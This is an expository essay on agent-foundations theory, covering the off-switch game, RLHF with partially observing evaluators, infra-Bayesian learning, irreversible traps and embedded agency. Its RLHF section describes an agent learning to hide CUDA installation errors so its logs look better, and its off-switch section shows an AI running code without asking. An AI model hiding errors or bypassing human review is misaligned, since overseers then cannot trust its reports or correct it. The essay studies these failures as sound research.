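In *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*, Altair asks when good behaviour implies a particular kind of inner structure, a question that comes from John Wentworth, another researcher in agent foundations. Altair tentatively guesses that the structure has a model of the world that the agent updates with new observations, a planning part that uses the model to predict the results of possible actions, and some record of which results are better. Altair hopes for a theorem that gives a minimum amount of this structure for any policy, based on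 how well the policy does, how long it has run and how short its description is. Altair would find a disproof just as interesting, since it would show that something quite unlike an agent can do well everywhere.

An agent can do well in a narrow class of environments without a world model. For example, a robot that keeps its hand on the left wall will get out of any maze without loops, and it needs neither a model nor a plan. Altair therefore wants a diverse class of environments, and limits the length of the policy's description to exclude tables that list what to do in every case.

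Success is stronger evidence of structure when there are many states. The correct beeps for 20 states and 5 actions would fit in a small file, so success there is weak evidence of any structure. The correct beeps for the whole flat are too many to store, so a robot that wins most of those bets must work out its answers from something much shorter, such as the rule that all the drawers share. This still doesn't show that the robot has Altair's three parts, because a short program can give the right answers without keeping its model separate from its plans.

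Another way to exclude tables is to make the world grow. *Robust Finite Policies are Nontrivially Structured* considers a series of environments, each of which adds new states, and possibly new goals, to the previous one. A policy's performance is the sum of its chances of success over all starting states and goals, and a policy is more robust than another if its performance eventually grows faster. A finite table lists actions for some inputs and takes one default action for the rest. Its entries cover only finitely many starting states and goals, and on all the others it does exactly as well as a policy that always takes the default action, so it cannot be more robust than that policy.

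A policy more robust than every constant policy is therefore not a finite table. If such a policy is a finite-state machine, it must choose each of at least two actions on infinitely many inputs, which it can do only by going round loops. The post describes the result as at least two loops that sort inputs into different actions, but one loop can be enough, as in the bird that alternates between two levers. The post acknowledges that this is far from showing that the policy is an agent.

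This argument works even if the environment isn't communicating and the world grows without limit, but the agent must be able to see where it starts. Suppose a robot is at one of an endless row of flats with identical front doors, and has to turn the handle and then push. A table with two entries, "turn the handle first" and "push next", succeeds at every door, while a robot that always turns the handle or always pushes never gets in. The table is therefore more robust than either constant policy. If the doors were numbered, each flat would need its own entries, and a finite table would run out. In Altair's version of the problem, the policy sees only observations, so any proof would have to handle cases like these identical doors.

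## Deference and human feedback when one side sees less

So far, the agent has been unable to see the hidden state, but a person supervising an agent may see less than the agent does. Two well-known results about supervision assume that the person sees everything relevant. One is about when an agent should let a person switch it off, and the other is about what a program can learn from a person's judgements of its behaviour.

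### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that wants the best outcome for a human but is unsure what the human wants. The robot is considering an action worth U to the human, where U may be negative. It can bypass the off switch and act at once, for a payoff of U, switch itself off, for a payoff of 0, or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it, for U, or switch the robot off, for 0. The human knows U, while the robot has only a probability distribution over it.

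Suppose the robot in the flat is considering throwing away a pile of old papers. It thinks there is a 70% chance that this is worth 10 points to the flatmate, and a 30% chance that the papers matter and it is worth −20. Acting at once is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1 point on average. If the robot asks first, the flatmate agrees only in the good case, so asking is worth 7 points, which is 6 more than the next best choice. In general, the gain from asking a rational human is the smaller of

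Pr(U > 0) × E[U | U > 0] and Pr(U < 0) × E[−U | U < 0]

Neither number can be negative, so the robot never loses by deferring. It strictly gains if it thinks the action could be either good or bad. Deferring helps for the same reason that listening before opening a door helps in the tiger problem. The robot cannot see the flatmate's preferences, and the flatmate's answer is a free observation of them.

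Asking helps only if the human's answer depends on U. If the human allows actions at random, asking is never better than the better of the other two choices. A robot that is certain what the human wants also gains nothing by asking, and does worse if the human makes mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car that is taking a toddler to preschool and should not offer the toddler an off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers any beliefs the robot may have and any pattern of human error, and shows that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

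The proof relies on full observation when it assumes that a rational human allows the action exactly when U is positive. The human can do this only if they know both what the action will lead to and what they want. A rational human who lacks a relevant fact can only go by the average of U over the possibilities they cannot tell apart.

### Two partial views of one computer

Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, keep the robot's three choices and the shared payoff, but let the human and the AI each see only part of the state. In their example, a user wants to delete some files. The computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, with equal probability, and only the user knows which. The AI has obtained some code for the job, which is equally likely to be legacy or modern code, and only the AI knows which. Running the code has these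 payoffs for both of them, and not running it gives 0:

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Suppose the AI always asks before running the code. Running it is worth −1 on average to a user with version 1.0, who therefore refuses, and +2 to a user with version 2.0, who agrees. The user with version 1.0 refuses even legacy code, which would be worth 3 points, because they cannot tell it from the modern code that would crash the computer. The AI can avoid this loss by running legacy code without asking.

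| What the AI does | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| Never asks | 0.5 |
| Always asks | 1 |
| Runs legacy code at once and asks about modern code | 1.75 |
| Tells the user which code it has, then always asks | 2 |

If the AI cannot send messages, the third plan is best, so a rational AI sometimes bypasses a rational human who has exactly the same goal. If it can describe the code, always asking is best again. Garber and colleagues prove that always asking is best whenever the AI can pass on everything it has observed. Passing on everything is easy when there are only two kinds of code, but much harder when the AI has read a million lines of it.

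The original result can still hold when part of the state is hidden. Always deferring remains optimal if the AI's observation adds nothing to what the human's reveals about the state, even if neither sees all of it. Never deferring is optimal if the human's observation adds nothing to the AI's. In both cases, the better-informed side can make every decision as well as the two could together. The original theorem therefore requires the human to know at least as much as the AI about what the action will lead to, which is a weaker condition than full observability. In the file example, each side knows something the other does not.

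The example shows that sharing the human's goal does not guarantee deference. The AI does no harm here, since running legacy code at once is better for the user too. Garber and colleagues point out that the lack of deference becomes worrying if the payoff leaves out some of what the human cares about, as the goals we can write down often do.

### More information and less deference

It is tempting to conclude that an AI will defer more if we give the human more information. Garber and colleagues refute this with a variation in which the computer is equally likely to run version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0:

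| | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

If the user sees only the first digit of the version number, the AI should always ask. The user agrees only with version 2.0, and the average payoff is 1. (An appendix to the paper gives 2/3, but the payoffs average 1.)

If the user sees the full number, they also agree when the version is 1.1. This is right for code B, where the stakes are higher. But with code A, the user now refuses a gain of 1 on version 1.0 and accepts a loss of 2 on version 1.1. The AI gets a higher average payoff by running code A without asking (4/3) than by always asking (7/6).

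Giving the AI less information can also make it defer less. In another example, an assistant offers to fix bugs for a programmer who may be a novice or an expert. If the assistant can tell whether there are few, some or many bugs, it should ask unless there are many, but if it can't tell "some" from "many", it should ask only when there are few.

In these examples, giving either side more information raises the payoff, and Garber and colleagues show that it can never lower the best achievable payoff. This result assumes that the human draws the right conclusions from being asked. If the human ignores what the AI's request reveals, giving them more information can lower the payoff. In one example, the average payoff falls from 1/2 to 1/3, so an AI maximizing the payoff would do better if the human knew less.

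Limited communication can have equally odd effects. Garber and colleagues describe an AI with three possible observations that always defers when it cannot send messages, can be made to defer as rarely as you like when it has two messages to choose from, and always defers when it has three. Their example needs a small repair because, with the published payoffs, an AI with two messages can do equally well by always deferring and sending the same message for two of its observations. Raising one of the payoffs by half breaks the tie without changing the rest of the result.

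These results all prove that an outcome is possible without measuring how often it occurs. Garber and colleagues leave open whether such examples are common in the real world, and they assume a single decision, a rational human and no penalty for asking. Deciding whether any pair of policies reaches a given payoff is NP-complete even in this one-step game, so real people and AI systems may not find the best pair.

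### Feedback on behaviour that the human only partly sees

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a standard method for training language models. People compare records of an agent's behaviour, a program estimates the rewards that would explain their choices, and the agent learns to earn as much of the estimated reward as it can. In the usual theory, a person prefers record s to record s′ with probability

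σ( β [G(s) − G(s′)] ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here G(s) is the total reward in the record, and β measures how reliably the person picks the better one. Each value of σ comes from only one x, so the choice probabilities determine the difference in total reward between any two records. These differences determine G up to a constant, which doesn't affect which policy is best. The first step of the argument assumes full observation, because the formula contains G(s), the value of what actually happened.

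In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) suppose instead that the agent sees everything but the person sees only part of each record. The person assigns a probability to each thing that might have happened and judges the record by the probability-weighted average of the total reward, G_obs(s). If the same events always look the same to the person, then RLHF learns G_obs instead of the actual total reward, G, and trains the agent to produce behaviour that looks good to the person.

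Let J be a policy's true average total reward and J_obs its apparent one. The person's errors have two parts:

E⁺ = average of max(0, G_obs − G), and E⁻ = average of max(0, G − G_obs)

E⁺ measures how much the person overestimates the agent's results, and E⁻ how much they underestimate them. Lang and colleagues define two failures by comparing a policy with a reference policy:

- Deceptive inflation means that the policy has a higher E⁺ and a higher J_obs. It looks better, and the person overestimates it more.
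- Overjustification means that the policy has a lower E⁻ and a lower J. The person underestimates it less, but the results are worse. An example is a student who spends a whole meeting proving to a supervisor that last week's work was done, leaving no time to plan the next step.

Suppose RLHF selects a policy that is not truly optimal, and take as the reference a truly optimal policy that RLHF would not select. Lang and colleagues prove that the selected policy must show at least one of the two failures. This follows from the identity

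J_obs = J + E⁺ − E⁻

The selected policy has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the reference, so its E⁺ − E⁻ must be higher. Either its E⁺ is higher, which is deceptive inflation, or its E⁻ is lower, which is overjustification. The theorem classifies these failures, but they do not always occur, because the policy that looks best may also be the best. The term "deceptive" does not imply that the agent intends to deceive anyone.

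### Hiding an error and proving a point

Lang and colleagues illustrate both failures with an agent that installs graphics drivers and may then try to install CUDA, a package for computing on graphics cards. Installing the drivers earns 1 point, and installing CUDA earns another 10. A failed attempt at CUDA loses 5 points, or 6 if the agent hides the error message. The person sees only a log. If the log ends after the drivers are installed, the agent may have stopped there, or it may have tried CUDA, failed and hidden the error.

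In the trusting case below, CUDA installs successfully half the time, and the person thinks there is a 50% chance that such a log hides a failure. In the suspicious case, CUDA installs successfully 10% of the time, and the person thinks the chance of a hidden failure is 90%.

| Policy | Trusting: true value | Trusting: apparent value | Suspicious: true value | Suspicious: apparent value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
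| Stop after the drivers | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Try CUDA and show any error | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Try CUDA and hide any error | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

With the trusting person, the agent learns to hide errors even though showing them is better, which is called deceptive inflation. With the suspicious person, the agent should stop after installing the drivers, but stopping looks like a hidden failure, so the agent makes a visible attempt that will probably fail. This is called overjustification.

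These failures also depend on the person's beliefs staying the same whatever the agent does. A person who knew that the agent always hides its errors would read a short log as a failure, so hiding them would no longer improve the agent's feedback. More generally, Lang and colleagues note that an ideal reasoner who knew the agent's exact policy and the environment's rules would give correct feedback even without seeing anything, though they consider this case unrealistic.

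The example has seven states and a simulated person, so we can't use it to estimate how often trained systems hide errors; we need experiments for that. Lang and colleagues cite two 2024 studies, by Denison and colleagues and by Wen and colleagues, as detailed evidence that deceptive behaviour can emerge when evaluators see only part of what happened or have little time.

### Modelling what the person sees

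A natural remedy is to give the learning program information about what the person can see and what they believe. The program can then look for rewards that explain the person's judgements of the log, instead of falsely assuming, as standard RLHF does, that the person is judging what really happened. Even then, the feedback may not contain enough information to determine the rewards.

In the CUDA example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent had turned error messages off. If the person thinks the two cases are equally likely, their feedback reveals only the average value of the two kinds of success. Both are actually worth 10, but the person would make the same choices if a success were worth 0 with error messages on and 20 with them off. An agent trained on the second pair of values would hide its errors, and no amount of feedback of this kind would correct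 it.

Lang and colleagues describe exactly what remains unknown. Let Γ be the map that turns rewards for states into total rewards for records, and B the map that turns those totals into the person's estimates. Apart from a constant, the feedback leaves G uncertain by the set

ker B ∩ im Γ

which contains every change in total rewards that some change in the states' rewards could produce and that leaves all the person's estimates the same. If the set contains only zero, the feedback determines the best policy.

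This happens in a second example, where the agent installs Python and may then install NumPy, a numerical package. A successful NumPy installation normally leaves no message, so the log looks the same as if the agent had stopped after Python. The person can recognise every other outcome, and because rewards belong to states, those judgements determine the value of stopping. The person's estimate for the ambiguous log is a known mixture of the value of stopping and the value of a silent success, so the program can calculate the second.

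In four test cases with a simulated person, standard RLHF never found the best policy, while the corrected method found it in three. Lang and colleagues attribute one of those successes to luck, because the feedback was ambiguous there too. They also prove that small mistakes about the person's beliefs cause only small errors in the estimated rewards, provided the feedback is not ambiguous. The corrected method is still far from practical, because it needs the probability the person assigns to every possible course of events, and people do not form such detailed beliefs about complex environments.

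*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) develops this approach for more general models of what people believe. It calls a model complete if the person's feedback unambiguously determines the total rewards. A model can be complete without describing the person correctly, and the guarantee requires both.

### When the agent sees less than the person

In other recent work, the agent lacks information that the person has, as in the original off-switch game. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026) considers an agent that must learn a user's preferences over many rounds. A round is ambiguous if even the best guess from the conversation so far has at least some fixed chance of being wrong. If a fixed share of rounds is ambiguous and the agent never asks before acting, its number of errors grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

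If an agent asks k well-chosen questions, each with m possible answers, its chance of error in an ambiguous round falls to at most 1/mᵏ. For example, if 200 of 1,000 requests are ambiguous, asking three such yes-or-no questions about each reduces the expected number of errors on them to at most 25. This supports the original argument for deference when the user knows the answer. But the bound for agents that never ask follows almost directly from the definition of an ambiguous round, and it does not measure how many real requests are ambiguous.

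*Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) considers a system that receives a user's text and clicks but cannot observe the user's goals, beliefs or mood. The latest observation does not reveal these, so the paper makes the estimated reward depend on a belief state, which the system calculates with a learned model of the environment. The paper proves a bound on the error in the estimated reward, but whether belief states improve the estimate in practice depends on their accuracy and the preference data available.

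## Worlds larger than the agent

A large POMDP can represent the flat, the flatmate's memory and a user's mood, so hidden state alone is no objection to POMDPs. But theorems about learning in POMDPs usually also assume that the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses, that the agent can undo its mistakes, and that the agent is not part of the environment. Making the POMDP larger does not by itself make any of these assumptions true.

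### When the truth is not among the hypotheses

A learning problem is realizable if the true environment is one of the agent's hypotheses. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* uses coin flips to show what can happen when it is not. An agent assumes that the flips are independent, that the coin has a fixed bias, and that every bias is equally likely. After h heads in n flips, it gives the next head a probability of

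(h + 1) / (n + 2)

If the coin has a fixed bias, this number converges to it. If heads and tails strictly alternate, it converges to 1/2, which misses the pattern but is the best answer the hypotheses allow. If the flips come in runs that double in length (one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on), then at the end of each run the agent gives a probability of about 2/3 to the side that will not appear at all in the next run. It favours the wrong side for about the first third of every run, so these periods of error keep getting longer.

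An agent in the everyday world cannot expect its problem to be realizable. The world is too complicated to describe in full, and no agent can work with a hypothesis that takes more computation than the agent has. The world also contains the agent, so a complete hypothesis would have to include a complete model of the agent.

A commenter doubted that the second limit matters for learning. Suppose a learner has to find out which of two rules is assigning a number to every network of points and links. The first rule gives the size of the largest group of points that are all linked to one another, and the second gives the size of the largest group with no links between them. Both are infeasible to calculate for large networks. But a learner that can choose the network only has to ask about one with n points that are all linked. The answer is n under the first rule and 1 under the second, so the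 learner can identify the rule without being able to calculate it.

According to one reply, the example is valid but such cases are contrived, because it is very unlikely that anyone could write down a set of hypotheses that an agent can feasibly learn and that includes an exact description of the universe. The reply is convincing for agents that have to act. An agent rewarded for predicting the numbers would gain little from knowing which rule was true if it could not calculate the answers.

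### Low regret on the list and failure outside it

One might hope that an agent with low regret on a broad list of environments would also do reasonably well in others. Matolcsi, who explains the problem for newcomers in *A very non-technical introduction to infra-Bayesianism*, has a counterexample. An agent has two buttons and knows that it loses a point whenever it presses Y and nothing when it presses X. After each press, a display shows 0 or 1. The agent's hypotheses are all the bandit environments, in which the odds of a 1 depend only on the button it has just pressed. It follows this policy:

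- Press Y for as long as the display has shown 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on from the start.
- After the first departure from this pattern, press X for ever.

If pressing Y produces a 1 with probability p, the pattern survives 2k presses with probability (p(1 − p))ᵏ, which is at most 1/4ᵏ. Adding up the chances that the agent is still pressing Y at each step gives an expected total loss of

(2 − p) / (1 − p + p²)

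The agent's total regret never exceeds 2.2 points, so its average regret per step shrinks to zero in every bandit environment. By the usual standard, this means the agent has learned the whole class of bandit environments.

In an environment where the display alternates between 0 and 1 whatever the agent does, the agent loses a point at every step forever. This is the worst possible result, even though the agent has known from the start that Y is the worse button.

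The failure can occur even when the pattern is imperfect. Matolcsi describes a policy that presses Y whenever, after n steps, the numbers of 0s and 1s differ by at most √n and at most √n pairs of neighbouring digits are equal. After 10,000 steps, this allows up to 100 equal pairs. Fair coin tosses would produce about 5,000, so this policy also has low regret in every bandit environment.

Adding finite communicating POMDPs to the list solves the problem for the alternating display, because a two-state machine can produce it. But the problem returns with the square-free sequence, which these POMDPs are very unlikely to follow for long. If we take any good policy and add the rule "press Y for as long as the display follows the square-free sequence", its regret hardly changes in any environment on the list. Matolcsi stresses that the missing patterns can be simple ones that the world might well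 produce.

He also agrees that there is no clear reason why an agent would have such a rule. A program that avoids the button with the worse record would press X in all these environments. The example proves that low regret on a list of environments does not guarantee low regret outside it, but it does not show that ordinary learning programs fail in this way.

Choosing the policy that does best on average over a prior rules out some of these failures. If the agent is certain that its presses do not affect the display, and at least one hypothesis gives every finite sequence some chance, then the best policy never presses Y. Without that certainty, it can still go wrong. Suppose each 1 on the display now loses the agent 10 points, and the digits repeatedly spell out a promise in Morse code that pressing Y until step 1,000 will bring a thousand zeros. The promise is false, and the next message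 makes a similar one about step 10,000. An agent whose prior keeps giving such promises a 50% chance will give up 1 point at step t for a chance of 10 points at step 10t as long as

5γ⁹ᵗ > 1

It therefore keeps obeying until about step 0.18/(1 − γ), or step 1,800 if γ is 0.9999.

This prior is contrived, and a more natural one might do better. Matolcsi cites a 2011 proof by Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane about an ideal predictor that considers every computable sequence and favours simple ones. If every second digit is 0, the predictor eventually learns this, even if the other digits follow no computable pattern. So a predictor with a broad enough prior can sometimes learn patterns in a world outside its hypotheses, but no computer could run this one exactly.

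### Hypotheses that describe part of the world

Infra-Bayesianism, a theory that developed from Vanessa Kosoy's research, is meant to provide guarantees without assuming that the agent has a complete description of its world. Each hypothesis is a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. For example, the hypothesis "every fourth digit is 0" includes every environment in which that is true, and the agent assigns no probabilities to the other digits.

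*What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* motivates this with a bet. There are two yes-or-no questions, each with a 50% chance that the answer is yes. Omega, who is very good at predicting people, chooses which one to ask. The player may refuse to bet, or may bet on an answer, winning $1.10 if it is right and losing $1 if it is wrong.

Bob, a conventional Bayesian, assumes the answer he plans to give does not affect which answer is true, so he expects to gain 5 cents per bet. But he would get both questions right only a quarter of the time. The rest of the time, Omega can ask him one he gets wrong, so he loses 47.5 cents per bet on average. Ingrid, an infra-Bayesian, considers every way Omega might choose and judges each option by its worst case. Every bet has a negative worst case, so she refuses.

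Bob could also avoid the loss by including the hypothesis that Omega picks the questions he will get wrong. The example therefore shows that a Bayesian needs to have thought of the right hypothesis about Omega, not that he must keep losing. Ingrid's caution covers cases she has not thought of in detail, but until she learns more, she also refuses good bets when somebody picks the question by tossing a coin.

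The general rule scores a policy π on a hypothesis Θ by its value in the worst environment that Θ allows:

V(π, Θ) = min over e in Θ of V(π, e)

Regret is the shortfall from the best possible score:

Regret(π, Θ) = max over π′ of V(π′, Θ) − V(π, Θ)

If the true environment e belongs to Θ, then V(π, e) is at least V(π, Θ), and so

V(π, e) ≥ max over π′ of V(π′, Θ) − Regret(π, Θ)

An agent with low regret on Θ therefore does nearly as well in the real environment as the best worst-case policy for Θ, even if it never learns anything about the environment beyond Θ. The real environment must still satisfy one of the agent's hypotheses, but this is much easier when a hypothesis only has to describe part of the world. Kosoy proved that an agent can have low regret on every hypothesis in a class of finite, communicating POMDPs whose transition probabilities may vary within given sets. "Communicating"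 here means that the agent can get from any state to any other, whichever allowed probabilities apply.

### How much the guarantee is worth

Suppose an agent gets a point for each digit it guesses correctly in the square-free sequence, and one of its hypotheses is "every fourth digit is 0". In the worst case, an opponent chooses each of the other digits after seeing the agent's guess, so that the guess is always wrong. The best policy for this hypothesis still gets a quarter of the digits right by guessing 0 at every fourth step. A low-regret agent must therefore get at least about a quarter right in the long run. A conventional agent whose hypotheses are finite-state machines has no such guarantee and could get every digit wrong.

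But 25% is a low standard, since tossing a coin would get half the digits right. An agent can also meet the guarantee without learning the pattern it is based on. If it always guesses 1, it gets every fourth digit wrong but is still right 61% of the time. Adding the hypothesis that every fourth and every ninth digit is 0 raises the guarantee only to a third.

Matolcsi says he is only moderately satisfied with this result and would have preferred a proof that the agent learns the fourth digits. Kosoy thinks that overall success matters more than any particular guess. A reply to Matolcsi's post adds that a wrong guess at one step might make other digits easier to guess. This is a fair defence if the environment may respond to the agent, but it does not apply when the agent is watching a sequence that nothing can influence.

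Whether the guarantee prevents a failure also depends on what is at stake. Return to the agent that loses 10 points for each 1 on the display and one point for pressing Y, and suppose it presses Y whenever the display follows the square-free sequence. An opponent who wants to harm the agent can show as many 1s as the hypothesis allows, or can show fewer 1s to make the agent press Y. The average losses per step are:

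| Digits that must be 0 | Opponent shows as many 1s as possible | Opponent shows the square-free sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Every fourth | 7.5 | 7.1 |
| Every fourth and every ninth | 6.7 | 7.1 |

With only the first hypothesis, the opponent does more harm by ignoring the agent's weakness, so the weakness adds almost nothing to the agent's regret and the theorem does not rule it out. With the second hypothesis, the opponent does more harm by exploiting the weakness, so a low-regret agent cannot have that weakness. The guarantee rules out smaller mistakes the more closely some hypothesis matches the environment.

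Matolcsi hopes that a fairly short list of partial descriptions will be close enough to any environment an agent is likely to meet, but he does not know of strong results showing this and is sceptical that they will come. His examples support his scepticism, because the proven guarantees are often weaker than what a very simple policy achieves. A later paper, which its co-author introduces in *New paper infra-Bayesian decision estimation theory*, extends a very general theory of regret bounds for bandits and reinforcement learning to infra-Bayesian hypotheses, though its bounds are not quite as tight as the originals. The paper gives the theory a firmer mathematical basis, but does not show which partial descriptions would be enough for everyday life.

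### Mistakes that cannot be undone

An agent can include the true environment among the possibilities it considers and still be unable to learn to act well in it. Suppose its first action is to press X or Y. In environment E, X leads to a reward of 1 at every later step and Y leads to a reward of 0 forever. In environment F, the rewards are swapped. An agent that presses X with probability p expects to lose a share 1 − p of the possible reward in E and a share p in F. These shares add up to 1, so the agent expects to lose at least half of the possible reward in at least one of the environments. A longer life does not help, because by the time the agent finds out which environment it is in, it can no longer change the outcome.

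Each of these environments is an MDP with three states, all visible to the agent. The problem comes from a trap, an action whose bad consequences cannot be undone, and not from hidden state or size. Small MDPs can represent traps, but the usual learning theorems exclude traps by assuming that the environment is communicating.

The everyday world has many traps, including the canal under the robot's window. Matolcsi regards them as a big open question that neither conventional nor infra-Bayesian learning theory answers. In the discussion of *How important are MDPs for AGI safety*, Michael Cohen made the stronger claim that regret bounds are unrealistic for a very capable agent, because no action in the real world is recoverable. Whenever the agent chooses for itself, we cannot be sure it has chosen well. If it instead asked a perfect teacher about every action, it would be useless.

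Kosoy replied that a subjective regret bound does not require every action to be recoverable, although some must be approximately recoverable. Such a bound is relative to the agent's own beliefs. For example, it can limit the agent's regret averaged over its prior. If the agent above gives E a probability of 99%, it can press X and lose only 1% of the possible reward on average.

Averaging still does not remove the problem. With equal probabilities for E and F, the average loss is one half whatever the agent does. More generally, if every environment on the list has a fixed positive probability, the average regret can shrink to zero only if the regret in each environment also shrinks to zero. A subjective bound can therefore be small when there are traps only if the agent starts with beliefs that let it avoid most of them. A robot that knows that drawers are harmless but windows may not be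 can safely experiment with the drawers. That knowledge has to come from its designers or from safe experience, and if it is wrong, the bound offers no protection.

Kosoy also argued that a theory of how to deal rationally with irreversible actions should lead to mathematical conditions of its own, some of which may resemble regret bounds, and that finite MDPs are the natural place to look. The example of E and F supports starting with finite MDPs, since three states are enough to show the whole difficulty. Kosoy's other defence, that recoverable environments are a sanity test for learning algorithms, does not depend on whether the real world has traps.

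Cohen's claim that no action is recoverable is true only if recovering means returning to exactly the same state. Regret bounds require less than that. If the robot breaks a cup and loses 100 points over the rest of its life, the loss becomes a negligible share of its total as its life gets longer. But he is right about guarantees for the real world, because a single pair of environments like E and F makes it impossible to guarantee low regret on the whole list. An agent that asked for help only before actions that may be irreversible would be more useful than Cohen's pupil, but it would still have to recognise those actions, and the person would have to know the answer.

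### A small agent in a big world

The third assumption is that the agent stands outside its environment. But a robot is part of its environment, since its processor can overheat or get wet, and another program could change its code. Researchers call this embedded agency. An embedded agent cannot have a perfect model of everything around it. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* points out that other agents create a similar limit. If Omega can model Bob perfectly, Bob cannot model Omega equally well, because his model would have to include a perfect copy of himself.

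Javed and Sutton's big world hypothesis (2024) starts from the idea that the world is bigger than the agent. The agent may therefore lack the capacity to learn the best fixed policy, and should keep adjusting an approximate one to its current circumstances. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) similarly argue that treating learning as finding a solution, instead of as adaptation, is one of three dogmas of reinforcement learning.

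For example, suppose a robot works in a building of 1,000 flats where nobody ever moves anything, and spends a month in each flat before moving to another at random. With unlimited memory, the robot eventually learns where everything is and has nothing left to learn. If it can remember only one flat at a time, it should forget the last flat and learn the new one whenever it moves, so it never finishes learning even though the building never changes.

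Kumar, Lewandowski and colleagues (2024), in *The Need for a Big World Simulator*, turn this idea into two requirements for test environments. They measure an agent's capacity by how much information its internal state can hold about its history, and its error by how far its predictions are from those of an agent that remembers everything. The first requirement is that extra capacity must keep paying off. The lowest possible error L for capacity c should fall as a power of c:

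L(c) ∝ 1/cᵏ

With k = 1, ten times the capacity gives a tenth of the error. In many standard tests, the benefit of extra capacity runs out much sooner. The second requirement is that the best agent of any finite capacity never stops learning, as in the building with 1,000 flats.

Their example is Rule 110, a row of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. With an unlimited row, this rule can carry out any computation. The agent sees only part of the row and has to predict what it will see next. In their experiment, the prediction error fell roughly as a power of the depth of the agent's neural network. The simulations they illustrate use a finite row with its ends joined, so each is strictly a finite-state machine. This is good evidence that a finite world with very simple rules can be "big" for the agents in it.

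It does not show that everyday tasks have this property. A robot that only has to fetch the key from drawer 17 needs three states and can stop learning once it knows how the drawer works. The big world hypothesis is most plausible for an agent that must deal with whatever it meets.

### An agent simulated inside its environment

Kumar and colleagues limit the agent's capacity by assumption. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) criticizes such limits as arbitrary and derives one by modelling the agent as part of the computation that makes up its environment.

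Their environment is a Markov process on infinitely many cells, with only finitely many of them non-blank at any time. It must be able to simulate any computer program, and every cell must follow the same local rule. One example is Conway's Game of Life, on an infinite square grid. A cell is on at the next step if exactly three of its eight neighbours are on now, or if it is on now and exactly two of them are.

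The agent is a finite group of these cells. Some hold its input x, some its output y and the rest its internal state θ. As the environment's rule runs, the agent produces an output and a new internal state:

y = π(x; θ) and θ′ = u(x; θ)

Lewandowski and colleagues prove that the agent faces a POMDP with countably infinitely many states, provided that its input cells include everything outside its internal state that can affect that state during one of the agent's own steps. Because the agent has finitely many internal states, it also cannot produce some sequences of behaviour, however large it is.

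The condition on the inputs is hard to meet. In the Game of Life, a cell's next value depends on its eight neighbours, but its value two steps later can depend on 24 surrounding cells. If one step of the agent takes 100 steps of the grid, the agent has to read every cell within 100 cells of its internal state. A robot's camera does nothing like this. We could meet the condition by counting every physical influence on the robot as an input, but then a hammer blow to its processor would count as an observation.

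Lewandowski and colleagues also propose a measure of how well an agent keeps adapting, which they call interactivity. Let K(b) be the length of the shortest program that produces the behaviour b, meaning a sequence of the agent's inputs and outputs. Interactivity is

K(future behaviour) − K(future behaviour given past behaviour)

An agent scores about zero if it always does the same thing, because its future is simple, or if it acts at random, because its past doesn't help predict its future. To score highly, an agent must behave in complicated ways that its past makes predictable. Lewandowski and colleagues prove that the highest possible score grows with the agent's capacity.

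They acknowledge that equating this score with adaptability is speculative. A device that plays a random-looking recording of 1,000 digits over and over adapts to nothing, yet it scores about 1,000 bits over the next 1,000 steps, because the digits are hard to describe from scratch and easy to copy from the past.

No program can calculate K in general, so the experiments use prediction errors instead. The agent predicts its own future behaviour, and its score is the error of a frozen copy of its predictor minus the error of a copy that keeps learning. Lewandowski and colleagues prove that an agent maximising this score does worse if it stops learning. But a predictor that stops learning is identical to its frozen copy, so the score is zero by definition. The theorem therefore has little bearing on agents with other goals, such as fetching keys.

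Lewandowski and colleagues' experiments had no external environment. At each step the agent produced a list of 1,000 numbers, which was also all it observed, and chose its actions by looking ten steps ahead. The experiments compared linear neural networks with standard nonlinear ones, all with several layers. The linear networks kept up their scores by producing slowly changing waves, and adding layers raised their scores much more than widening layers did. The nonlinear networks' scores collapsed. Lewandowski and colleagues suggest that their training method, which becomes unstable in deep networks, may explain part of the difference. The results may help people who design learning algorithms, but the experiments did not test an agent inside a larger world.

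The theorem about POMDPs shows that an agent can be part of its environment and still face a POMDP, so critics who appeal to embedded agency need to explain what a POMDP leaves out. One thing the POMDP in the proof leaves out is the agent's freedom to choose. Its hidden state is the whole grid, including the agent's own cells, so the state already determines the agent's next action. In an ordinary POMDP, the agent can compare different actions in the same state. Here a different action would require a different state of the world, and the theorem does not specify which one.

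The POMDP in the theorem also has none of the properties that make POMDPs useful for proving results about learning. It has infinitely many states, so results about finite communicating POMDPs do not apply. It need not be communicating, since some patterns in the Game of Life can never arise from an earlier pattern, so no action could bring them back once they are gone. The agent also cannot include an exact model of the POMDP among its hypotheses and compute with it, because the environment contains the agent and much else. The theorem therefore supports using a POMDP as an outside observer's description of an embedded agent, but the agent still has to learn about a world that it cannot fully represent.
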